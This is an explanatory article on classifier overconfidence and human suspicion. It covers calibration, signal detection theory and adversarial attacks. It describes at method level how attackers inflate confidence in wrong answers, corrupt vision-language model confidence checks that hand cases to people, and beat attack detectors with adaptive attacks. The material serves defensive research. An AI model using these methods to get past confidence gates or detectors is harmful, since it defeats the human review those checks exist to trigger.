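# Human suspicion and classifier overconfidence on deceptive inputs

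## What it means to doubt an input

Intelligence analysts and police detectives spend much of their time judging evidence, such as whether an object is a launcher or a truck, or whether a confession is true or invented. Classifiers, which are programs that assign an input such as an image to one of a fixed set of categories, now do some of that work. An opponent can mislead both people and classifiers with false evidence. A mistaken observer, human or machine, usually does more damage when confident than when doubtful enough to hold back. Confidence here means the probability that an observer assigns to its own answer being right.

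In a US Air Force test, an experimental target-recognition program was about 90% confident but right about 25% of the time, even though no enemy had interfered. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then received data from a second sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, and Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data.

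The test is old and concerned one experimental program, so it doesn't show how well current systems find missiles. Simpson's account also doesn't describe combat, although Air Force Times wrote of accuracy "in real conditions" when it retold the story in 2026. The case is useful because it separates a failure of accuracy, misidentifying missiles, from a failure of doubt, reporting 90% while doing so. The failure of doubt leaves an operator with no reason to look again.

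### From scores to probabilities

A classifier does not start from probabilities. For each category on its list it computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative, and the category with the highest score becomes the answer. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard version, in which z_k is the score for category k and K is the number of categories:

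p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the categories are launcher, truck and bus, and an image gets scores of 4, 1 and 0. The classifier takes the exponential of each score, which gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their total to get 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. It therefore reports "launcher" with 94% confidence. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same 94%. The percentages have to add up to 100% across the listed categories, so a photograph of a haystack also comes out as some mixture of launcher, truck and bus.

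Engineers can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer by dividing every score by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the example, a temperature of 2 lowers the launcher's share from 94% to 74%, and a temperature of one half raises it to 99.7%, but "launcher" remains the top answer. The 94% therefore depends partly on the temperature engineers choose. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature always makes a classifier less certain, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores guaranteed to leave every answer unchanged.

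### Calibration and resolution

The usual way to choose the temperature is to aim for calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level. If a classifier gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To measure the error, Guo and colleagues sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For one of their networks, which sorted small pictures into 100 categories, tuning the temperature cut the average gap from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

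Those figures are for networks from 2017, and Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used for tuning and the images that came later were of the same kind. That assumption matters much more once an enemy is involved. Calibration depends on both the observer and the set of inputs. The Air Force program may have been perfectly well calibrated on slanted views of one missile, but on the new sensor the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 65 points.

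Tuning on easy material can even make things worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a classifier makes no mistakes at all on the tuning images, the standard procedure drives its confidence towards 100%. (Nobody has reported that this happened to Simpson's program, but "performed well when conditions were perfect" is the sort of record that would produce it.)

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence ratings will help identify wrong answers. An observer who reports 54% confidence in every answer and is right 54% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell anyone which answers to withhold because every rating is the same. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a similar example for a classifier. If four categories are equally common, a model that always assigns 25% to each is perfectly calibrated but useless.

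This observer lacks resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to measuring how people monitor their own judgments, describe the reverse case. A quiz player says "90%" on every question she gets right and "80%" on every question she gets wrong, and she gets 60% right. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident. But anyone who knows her habits can throw out every answer she gave with less than 85% confidence and keep only correct ones.

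A single score that mixes the two properties can hide this. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The quiz player's Brier score is 0.262. Someone with the same 60% accuracy who said "60%" every time would get a better score, 0.240, even though their confidence would give no help in deciding which answers to drop. The quiz player's confidence does give that help, so it is more useful to an observer facing deception.

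The common measure of resolution is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. For confidence, the two kinds are right and wrong answers. The quiz player gets 1.0, and the observer who always says 54% gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. A value below 0.5 means that the observer tends to be more confident when wrong. The AUROC can also measure how well an alarm separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, or genuine inputs from fake ones.

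Letting the observer abstain, by declining to answer or passing the case to someone else, gives a more practical picture. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) ranks a classifier's answers by some measure of reliability, discards them starting with the least reliable, and plots the accuracy of the rest as an accuracy-rejection curve. With an ideal measure, all the errors are discarded before any correct answer. The quiz player's curve reaches 100% once she has dropped 40% of her answers, but there is no reason to expect the 54% observer's curve to rise.

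Simpson's two figures show that the program was miscalibrated, but they don't show its resolution, which is how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If it reported 95% confidence on the quarter it got right and 88% on the rest, a higher confidence threshold would have screened out its errors. If it reported 90% on everything, no threshold could have separated the errors from the correct answers.

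### Where the falsehood sits

The Air Force program encountered something new. In wartime, operators and their software also encounter inputs that someone has arranged to deceive them, and these deceptions differ in where the falsehood lies.

A physical decoy, such as an inflatable tank in a field, puts false evidence in the world, and the camera accurately records it. Any clues are in the object or its surroundings, such as a cold engine or missing tyre tracks, and a careful observer has some chance of noticing them. Camouflage hides true evidence instead of adding false evidence. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

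An adversarial alteration exploits a particular classifier. The attacker designs a change to the input, often too slight for a person to see, that raises a wrong category's score above the right one's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official vocabulary for such attacks from NIST, the US standards institute. According to the OECD's summary, the vocabulary for classifiers and other predictive systems covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion means altering what a finished system receives, and poisoning means corrupting the data it learns from. Privacy attacks extract information and have little to do with doubt. Adversarial alterations can overlap with decoys, since a printed pattern stuck to a vehicle is both a physical object and an adversarial alteration.

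The third possibility is that a sensor or database contains false data, such as a forged position signal or a changed record. Any accompanying picture may be genuine, so examining it more closely does not help. Only comparing the data with an independent source can reveal the problem. A database can also be wrong when no one intended to deceive. On the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported, citing sources who had heard preliminary findings, that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school.

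The inputs in Simpson's test were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, but nobody had designed them to deceive. Defense One took the test as a reminder of how vulnerable AI can be to data spoofing by an adversary. That inference is fair, because a program that stays 90% confident when the camera angle changes will probably not flag a decoy it has never seen. But flagging strange angles doesn't show that a program can detect deception. It may still miss an adversarial alteration, because the attacker can design the input to resemble the training data.

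### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an analyst hears a briefing about decoys and afterwards calls more objects fake. She will catch more fakes whether she has become better at spotting them or just says "fake" more readily.

Signal detection theory separates the two. It needs the hit rate H, which is the share of fakes she calls fake, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of genuine objects she calls fake. The function z converts each rate into a distance on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a study of how well people tell liars from truth-tellers, uses the standard formulas:

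sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, or d′, is the ability to tell real from false, and zero means none. The criterion is how readily the observer says "false", and a negative value means a bias toward saying it. Suppose that before the briefing the analyst caught 69% of decoys and wrongly dismissed 31% of real launchers, which gives a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0. After it, she catches 84% of decoys and dismisses 50% of real launchers. Her d′ is still 1, but her criterion has fallen to −0.5, so she catches more decoys only by dismissing more real launchers.

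In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) asked police investigators and students to judge ten videotaped confessions by prison inmates, half of them invented. The investigators called 65.4% of the confessions true, and 42.1% of their judgments were correct. A second group of investigators, told beforehand that half the confessions were false, called 51.5% true. Their accuracy was 48.5%, no better than chance, and with only 20 investigators in that group, the difference from the first group is weak evidence of improvement. The instruction plainly made investigators less inclined to believe a confession, but it gave them no real skill at telling true confessions from false ones.

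Training does not reliably produce skill either. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found that training and experience did not improve investigators' ability to tell truth from deceit, but made them readier to answer "deceit". For fake news, researchers had disputed whether short games and videos about manipulation techniques sharpen people's judgment or merely make them reject more of everything. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that discrimination improved without people becoming more inclined to answer "false". Training can therefore improve discrimination, at least for that material, but a rise in suspicion is not by itself evidence that it has.

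Suspicion also differs from doubt about one's own answer. A detective who calls every confession false is as suspicious as possible, yet may feel certain each time. In the second confession experiment, the investigators rated their confidence at 7.03 out of 10 and the students rated theirs at 5.74, but neither group beat chance.

### Noticing, lowering confidence, withholding

Doubt protects people only when the observer notices that something is wrong with the input, lowers its confidence in the answer, and then withholds the answer or passes the case to another reviewer.

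A person who notices something strange about an input can become suspicious, which involves being uncertain, actively thinking about alternatives, and considering that someone may mean harm. Doubt in a machine requires much less, only that some quantity inside the program differ between strange inputs and ordinary ones.

Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. An analyst may see that a shadow falls the wrong way, attribute it to the time of day, and remain as confident as before. Or her confidence may drop from 90% to 70%, but she acts anyway because her orders don't allow her to answer "I don't know". A program may contain a signal that marks an input as odd while the softmax score on the operator's screen stays at 94%. Withholding an answer also depends on a threshold, which somebody has to set by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none. With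 a threshold of 80%, Simpson's program would have answered almost every time it was wrong, because its confidence stayed near 90% throughout.

The second step raises a measurement problem. A softmax share of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a person's "90% sure", even though they look like the same quantity, because the softmax share depends on the temperature. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw two versions of one image classifier that differed in confidence but not in accuracy. Both were about 94% accurate at recognising a type of immature white blood cell. In one version, more than 80% of the outputs were at most 10% or at least 90%. The other version's outputs were less extreme.

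People's general level of certainty can also be adjusted, much as changing a classifier's temperature setting adjusts its confidence. The 300 novices in that experiment began with judgments far too extreme for their skill. Those who had watched the hedging version gave less extreme probabilities afterwards, and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. They became no better than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

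Rating scales add another obstacle. In *Is this real?*, a comparison of people and machines on fabricated faces, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had participants rate each face from 1 (fake) to 10 (real), so one number recorded both verdict and confidence. Kassin and colleagues asked for the verdict first and then for confidence from 1 to 10. An 8 therefore means something different on each scale. As Fleming and Lau point out, a rating of "4" means little outside its experiment, whereas a stated probability of 0.7 can be checked against the facts.

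The order of the ratings can still be compared. AUROC depends only on whether right answers received higher ratings than wrong ones, so it works for both a ten-point scale and a softmax probability. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that it ignores an observer's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Abstention allows a similar comparison, in which the person and the classifier each drop the fifth of their answers they are least sure of, and the test is whose accuracy on the remaining answers improves more.

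To compare a person's confidence with a machine's, both should judge the same inputs with similar accuracy. AUROC tends to rise when a task is easy, so a machine's confidence can seem to separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than a person's does just because the machine is better at the task. For people, Fleming and Lau favour a correction that divides the skill an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence by the skill the person showed. A result of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence.

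## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar and attacked inputs

A softmax classifier whose only classes are launcher, truck and bus has no "none of these" option, so it must divide all the probability among those three even when the image shows a haystack. That alone doesn't make it overconfident, because it could give each class about 33%, and anyone reading those figures would look again. But the further the top score is above the other two, the more probability the top class gets, and training tends to make the gaps between scores wide.

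Training adjusts the network until the right category's score is well above the others on the training images. Those images include no haystacks, so training never teaches the network to give a haystack three similar scores. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the gaps between scores on familiar pictures in *ADS-C*, a paper on stopping rivals from copying a classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships, their classifier had a median gap of 14.4 between the top score and the runner-up, and its median confidence was above 99.999%. Two other classifiers, with 100 and 200 categories, had median confidences of 99.4% and 99.96%.

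The gaps also varied a lot from picture to picture. In the 100-category classifier, 13.4% of pictures had a gap below 1, which keeps confidence under about 73%. So even a very confident classifier gives some low ratings, but these help detect deception only if strange and doctored inputs receive them.

### Far from the training data

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, which are built from layers of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network assigns nearly full confidence to some category when an input is far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

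The proof starts from the fact that, as long as the same units stay at zero, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so each category's score is a linear function of the input. These functions change when a different set of units is at zero. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear functions.

Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a growing number moves it outward along a ray. The regions have no dents, so the ray can't leave one and come back to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. One category eventually leads by a steadily growing margin, which softmax turns into a confidence that approaches 100%. The result fails only if two categories have exactly the same slopes in that last region, which Hein and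 colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

With just two categories, softmax reduces to

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap)]

Suppose the launcher's score is 1 higher than the truck's at some point on the ray. The confidence in "launcher" is 73%. Ten times as far along the ray, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, ignoring the constant terms in the formulas. The second input is the same picture with every pixel value multiplied by ten, so it contains no more evidence of a launcher than the first.

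Choosing a better temperature doesn't solve this. A temperature of 10 would bring the gap of 10 back to 1 and the confidence back to 73%, but ten times farther out the confidence would again be 99.995%. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers fails too, because confidence passes any threshold below 100% if the input is far enough out.

Softmax is only part of the cause. Hein and colleagues also studied an older design, the radial basis function network, in which each training example contributes to the scores and its contribution fades with distance. Far from the training data, all the scores shrink towards zero, so the gaps between them disappear and softmax gives every category the same share. A classifier can therefore be built to have low confidence on distant inputs, but a ReLU network becomes more confident on them.

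The proof doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. To test the idea on images, Hein and colleagues took random noise, multiplied it until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, and then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. Four ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. So a classifier can be highly confident on meaningless images even when their pixel values are valid. But reconnaissance cameras rarely record such harsh, high-contrast static. An inflatable launcher in a field is much closer to the training photographs, so the theorem has little bearing on how confident a classifier will be on it.

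### Images made to fool

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that networks can be highly confident about valid images that are nonsense. A program imitated evolution by making random changes to a population of images, keeping those that raised a network's confidence in some category, and repeating this for thousands of generations. With a network that classified handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that people could not recognise as digits but that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

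A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the program altered images pixel by pixel, the median confidence across categories was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but 45 categories reached 99%. When it built images from regular patterns instead, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterned images contained a feature that set the category apart. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no recognisable ball. The network had been trained to tell baseballs from 999 other categories, and the stitching may be enough for that. Many of the images also repeated such a feature, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, confidence often dropped slightly. Extra stitching had raised confidence, even when there was more of it than a real baseball could have.

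Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit network with an extra category for fooling images. The retrained network recognised the old fooling images, but the evolutionary algorithm soon produced new ones that fooled it, and this continued through many rounds of retraining. An extra category covers only the kinds of nonsense images included in its training examples.

A search for high confidence selected every one of these famous images, so they don't show that classifiers are always confident. They show that a determined opponent can find such images, which matters for deception, but they are poor evidence of how classifiers respond to a strange object that turns up by chance. Even the search reached only 21.59% confidence for the median category when it worked pixel by pixel.

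### Confidence often falls on new kinds of input

A classifier's confidence usually drops when researchers show it pictures from an unrelated collection without searching for ones that produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found a mean confidence of 94.9% on new pictures from the same ten categories. The mean fell to 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 73.8% on photographs of classrooms. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 99.1% on digits and 65.4% on pictures of clothing.

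A mean confidence of 80% is still far too high for pictures on which every available answer is wrong. But confidence did help distinguish familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen familiar picture received higher confidence than a randomly chosen house number 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.850), and the figure was 97% for digits against clothing.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many familiar pictures the operator can tolerate rejecting. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass. With the digit network, 12% of the clothing pictures would also pass. With the CIFAR-10 network, 78% of the house numbers would pass, despite an AUROC of 0.85.

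More recent figures are similar. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 publicly released networks trained on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.890 for separating familiar pictures from pictures of house numbers, and 0.853 for separating them from photographs in CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 other categories.

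A classifier's confidence on an unfamiliar input depends largely on how the input is unfamiliar. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) compared several networks on two difficult benchmarks. The first consists of photographs of known categories, chosen because a standard network had misclassified them. Mean confidence on these was only 34% to 42%, and each network gave a wrong answer with over 95% certainty on fewer than 5% of the pictures. The paper's own design got under 10% right, so its confidence was much too high, but a strict confidence threshold would have stopped nearly all the errors. The second benchmark shows objects from outside the networks' categories. Standard networks, alone or averaged in groups, were more confident on average on these pictures than on ordinary pictures of objects they knew.

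Lu and colleagues suggest an explanation but didn't test it. A hard photograph of a known object still contains features of the right category, which compete with whatever misleads the network, so the scores stay close together. A photograph of an unknown object has no right category to compete, so a single feature can dominate. If this is correct and carries over from everyday photographs to military ones, a classifier would tend to be less confident about a half-hidden launcher than about a crude decoy with one strongly launcher-like feature.

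### How an attack raises confidence in the error

The usual attack on an image classifier starts with a picture it classifies correctly and a limit on how much each pixel value may change. Using a copy of the network, the attacker calculates which small change to each pixel would most raise a wrong category's score relative to the right one, makes those changes, and repeats the process until they reach the limit.

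The classifier in the first section gave an image scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, which softmax turned into 94% for "launcher". An attacker who wants the answer "truck" gradually changes the image so that the launcher's score falls and the truck's rises. When both scores reach 2.5, each label gets 48%, and an operator would see that the answer is doubtful. But the attacker has no reason to stop there. If the changes continue until the launcher's score is 0 and the truck's is 6, the classifier reports "truck" with 99.5% confidence, which is higher than its confidence in the right answer before the attack.

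The gap between the scores determines both the answer and the confidence, so the attacker didn't need a separate method to make the classifier confident. Pushing the gap further in the wrong direction raises confidence in the error. The same example suggests that a weak attack, which only just changes the answer, should result in lower confidence than a strong one.

Hein and colleagues' experiments show that a classifier can be more overconfident on inputs designed to fool it than on random noise. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5% on random noise and 94.9% on real pictures, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.827. They then altered the noise to raise the network's confidence. The result still looked like noise, but mean confidence rose to 100.0% (to one decimal place) and the AUROC fell to 0.035. For real pictures altered in an attack, the AUROC was 0.034.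 Both values are far below 0.5, which means the network was usually more confident on the altered images than on the real ones.

The changes to real pictures in that test were fairly large, up to a tenth of each pixel's range. Kalita and Singh used smaller changes. Each colour value in a pixel has 256 possible levels, and their attacker could move it by at most 2, 4 or 8. They ran the attack on all 14 networks with three random draws of test images, for 42 runs in total. The table gives the AUROC for telling untouched pictures from attacked ones, next to the results for merely unfamiliar pictures. It also includes a stability score that Kalita and Singh tested as an alternative to confidence.

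| Score | Attack, 2 levels | Attack, 4 levels | Attack, 8 levels | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Stability score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |

If one untouched picture and one attacked picture are picked at random, the attacked picture has the higher confidence 63% of the time with the weakest attack and 97.7% of the time with the strongest. With the strongest attack, an operator who reviews the least confident answers first would therefore review nearly all the untouched pictures before reaching most of the attacked ones. With the same networks and the same rule, the operator would have caught many of the house numbers.

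These figures don't show how large the difference in confidence is. If a classifier's typical confidence on ordinary pictures is above 99.9%, the difference may appear only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A screen that rounds to whole percentages may show 100% for both a genuine picture and a doctored one.

Reversing the rule and distrusting the most confident answers would work fairly well against this particular attack. But it would also reject the clearest genuine pictures, and it would accept house numbers and other unfamiliar objects, which tend to get less confident answers. An attacker who learned of the new rule could stop a little earlier, at a confidence typical of real pictures.

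#### A stability score and an attack designed to beat it

Kalita and Singh's stability score instead measures how little a classifier's answer and confidence change when a picture is slightly altered. They make six slightly altered versions of each picture, for example by rotating it two degrees, brightening it by a tenth or blurring it a little, and classify each one. The score averages two quantities: the share of the six versions that keep the original answer, and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six keep the answer and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90) / 2, or about 0.87.

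An attack often depends on a fine pattern of pixel changes that blurring or compression disturbs, so the classifier's answer flips more easily on an attacked picture. This is why the score still worked, at 0.829 to 0.726, where confidence had failed. On untouched pictures, the score was slightly worse than confidence at finding the networks' mistakes (0.904 against 0.920), and it required seven classifications per picture instead of one.

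The attacker in those tests knew nothing about the stability score, so Kalita and Singh also tested four of the networks against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. This attacker tried to change the answer while keeping the new answer stable under the six changes. When the attacker put heavy weight on stability, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09 with a limit of 4 levels and 0.05 with a limit of 8, meaning that attacked pictures looked more stable than genuine ones. But only 6% and 9% of those attacks changed the answer, compared with 98% and 100% when the attacker ignored stability.

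Kalita and Singh conclude that the attacker can fool the network or pass the check, but rarely both. Their middle setting, which puts a lighter weight on stability, is less reassuring. Attacks kept most of their original success, working 70% of the time at 4 levels and 86% at 8 levels, while the score became a weak detector, with its AUROC down to 0.67 in both cases. Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger adaptive attacks, which could weaken the defense further.

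#### CLIP

The networks described so far have fixed lists of categories. CLIP, an influential model from 2021, compares a picture with short written descriptions and picks the best match, so a user can supply a new list of descriptions without retraining the model. It still uses softmax to calculate its percentages.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks often make CLIP less uncertain than it was on the original images. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. On CIFAR-10, CLIP's accuracy fell from 88% to about 10% under one standard attack and to under 3% under another, and under both attacks CLIP could be less uncertain than on the originals. The researchers report the same trend on several other datasets.

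Unlike softmax, the uncertainty measure used by Lu, Tao and colleagues takes into account how strongly the picture matches the descriptions overall, and weak matches raise the uncertainty. In principle, that could catch a picture that resembles nothing on the list. But the measure often failed under attack, and the researchers had to retrain the model on attacked pictures before its uncertainty rose when it should.

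### Attacks on the confidence itself

All these attacks produce a wrong answer along with the false confidence. An attacker can also change the network's confidence without changing any of its answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) was the first paper to describe a general attack of this kind. The attack slightly lowers confidence on pictures the network gets right and raises it on pictures the network gets wrong, discarding any change that would alter an answer.

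In one example, a network labels two pictures "tank". One shows a tank, and the network is confident in its label. The other shows binoculars, and the network has low confidence in its mistaken label. After the attack, both labels are still "tank", but the network is now more confident about the binoculars.

Changing the temperature applies one setting to every picture, but the attack alters each picture separately, so it can change which answers rank as most trustworthy. It also needs smaller changes than an ordinary attack because it doesn't have to change the category the classifier chooses.

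Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a network that classified 77.67% of 50,000 test photographs correctly. They had full knowledge of the network and changed each pixel value by at most half a percent of its range. Accuracy stayed exactly the same, but almost all of the most confident fifth of the network's answers were now wrong.

They summarise the damage by averaging the error rate over every possible confidence threshold. The attack raised this average from 0.069 to 0.553. That is very close to 0.558, the worst possible score for a network with this accuracy, which it would get if it were more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. When the attacker knew only the network's answers and had to work out the changes on stand-in networks, larger changes still raised the average to 0.301.

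The attack also damaged the uncertainty estimates from more elaborate methods, including averaging several networks and training a network to decline hard cases. Averaging reduced the damage compared with a single network but did not prevent it.

An organisation that tracks its error rate to detect attacks would see no change here. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge a practical difficulty for the attacker, who has to know which of the network's answers are right to decide whether to push confidence up or down. A second, more accurate classifier could supply a good guess. An attacker with a simpler aim, such as getting decoys accepted as launchers, may not need one, because they can raise confidence in "launcher" wherever the network gives that answer.

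#### Pushing uncertainty up and down

Bayesian models are supposed to be less confident than ordinary networks on inputs unlike their training data. A Bayesian model averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights, while an ordinary network uses only one set. These predictions mostly agree on familiar inputs but tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones, which spreads the average over several categories.

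Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, designed an attack to remove that difference. They trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits, then showed it digits and printed letters from A to J. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one category has all the probability and largest when all categories share it equally. Before the attack, entropy was low for digits and high for letters. They then altered the digits to raise their entropy and the letters to lower it. At the largest change they tried, the difference between the two groups had almost disappeared. A filter that kept the least uncertain images had worked well before the attack, but now it passed a mixture of digits and letters. Accuracy dropped sharply however strict the filter was.

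Raising uncertainty on the digits was easier than lowering it on the letters. This suggests that an attacker could overwhelm an operator with false alarms more easily than get an unfamiliar input past them unnoticed. But the network had only two layers of ten units, and the task was one of the easiest in the field, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger systems. The experiment does show that averaging over many sets of weights doesn't automatically protect the resulting uncertainty estimates from attack.

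#### The same answer with a different confidence

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about pictures. Many systems built on them accept an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold and otherwise send the case to a person. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could corrupt that check without changing any character of the answer.

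The researchers tested four models on three sets of questions about pictures. For each of the twelve combinations, they took 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They measured the model's confidence in seven ways. Some methods used the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, others used small programs trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer was right, and one measured how stable the answer was when that activity changed slightly. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. Afterwards, the researchers had the model answer again and rejected any altered picture that changed the text of the answer.

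Confidence was a useful guide to which answers were right on untouched pictures, where the median AUROC across the seven readings was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. Under attack, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations. Of the 84 individual results, 83 were below 0.5, and the other was 0.520, about what guessing would give.

In that version the attacker knew which answers were correct, so it measures the most damage possible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know this and instead used the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering it where it was high and raising it where it was low. For the two readings on which they could test this fairly, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This milder result makes sense because an attacker with no other information can do little more than reverse the original ranking.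 A perfect reversal would turn an AUROC of 0.78 into 0.22, so such an attacker can do more damage when the original confidence signal is better.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated the check a real system would use. They set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on untouched pictures and kept it fixed. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on the question set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they adjusted the results to each model's normal error rate and aimed the attack at the check itself, the system did worse in all twelve combinations than if it had accepted every answer.

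The attack needs full access to the model's internals and a separate computation for each picture, and a picture altered for one model doesn't work on another. The danger is therefore greatest for systems built on models that anyone can download. Resaving the altered picture as a heavily compressed JPEG shrank the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. The main experiments used mostly short answers and confidence readings that need only one pass through the model. When the answers were long, the small programs that read internal activity stayed above chance for two of the four models, at 0.58 to 0.62, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not find a property of those models that explained why.

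## Methods that let a machine doubt, and how they fare under attack

Softmax confidence often rises under attack, so researchers have looked for other signals that an input is suspect. Many of these signals work well on strange inputs and on attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the signal, are a harder test, and Kalita and Singh's stability score became a weak detector under one.

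### An attacker who knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A fully informed attacker knows the classifier and the detector down to their internal settings. A partly informed attacker knows how the designers trained the detector but doesn't have the trained version, so the attacker has to build a copy, find pictures that fool it, and hope they also fool the original.

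One of the ten retrained the classifier with an extra category for attacked pictures, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done for fooling images. On handwritten digits it flagged 98.5% of attacks by an unaware attacker. A fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes to the picture that were only about 10% larger on average.

Another detector was a separate network whose only job was to output "attacked" or "genuine". It caught 98% of unaware attacks on digits. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier and treated the alarm as one more category, with this score:

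alarm score = (detector output + 1) × (classifier's top score)

A positive detector output means "attacked". Suppose "truck" leads with a score of 6. A detector output of 0.5 gives the alarm a score of 9, so the alarm wins, while an output of −0.5 gives it a score of 3, so "truck" stands. Any picture that the merged classifier labels "truck" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier worked 100% of the time.

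The same attack has a setting for how far the wrong category's score must exceed the others. At zero, the wrong category scores only slightly higher, and larger values make the classifier more confident in it. An attacker who knows that a detector flags unusually low or high confidence can therefore choose a setting that keeps confidence within the range the detector accepts.

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an unaware attacker, when that attacker used a strong method. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Results on digits were generally a poor predictor of results on harder data. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, for example, the extra-category and separate-network detectors caught 70% of unaware attacks only by also flagging 40% of genuine pictures.

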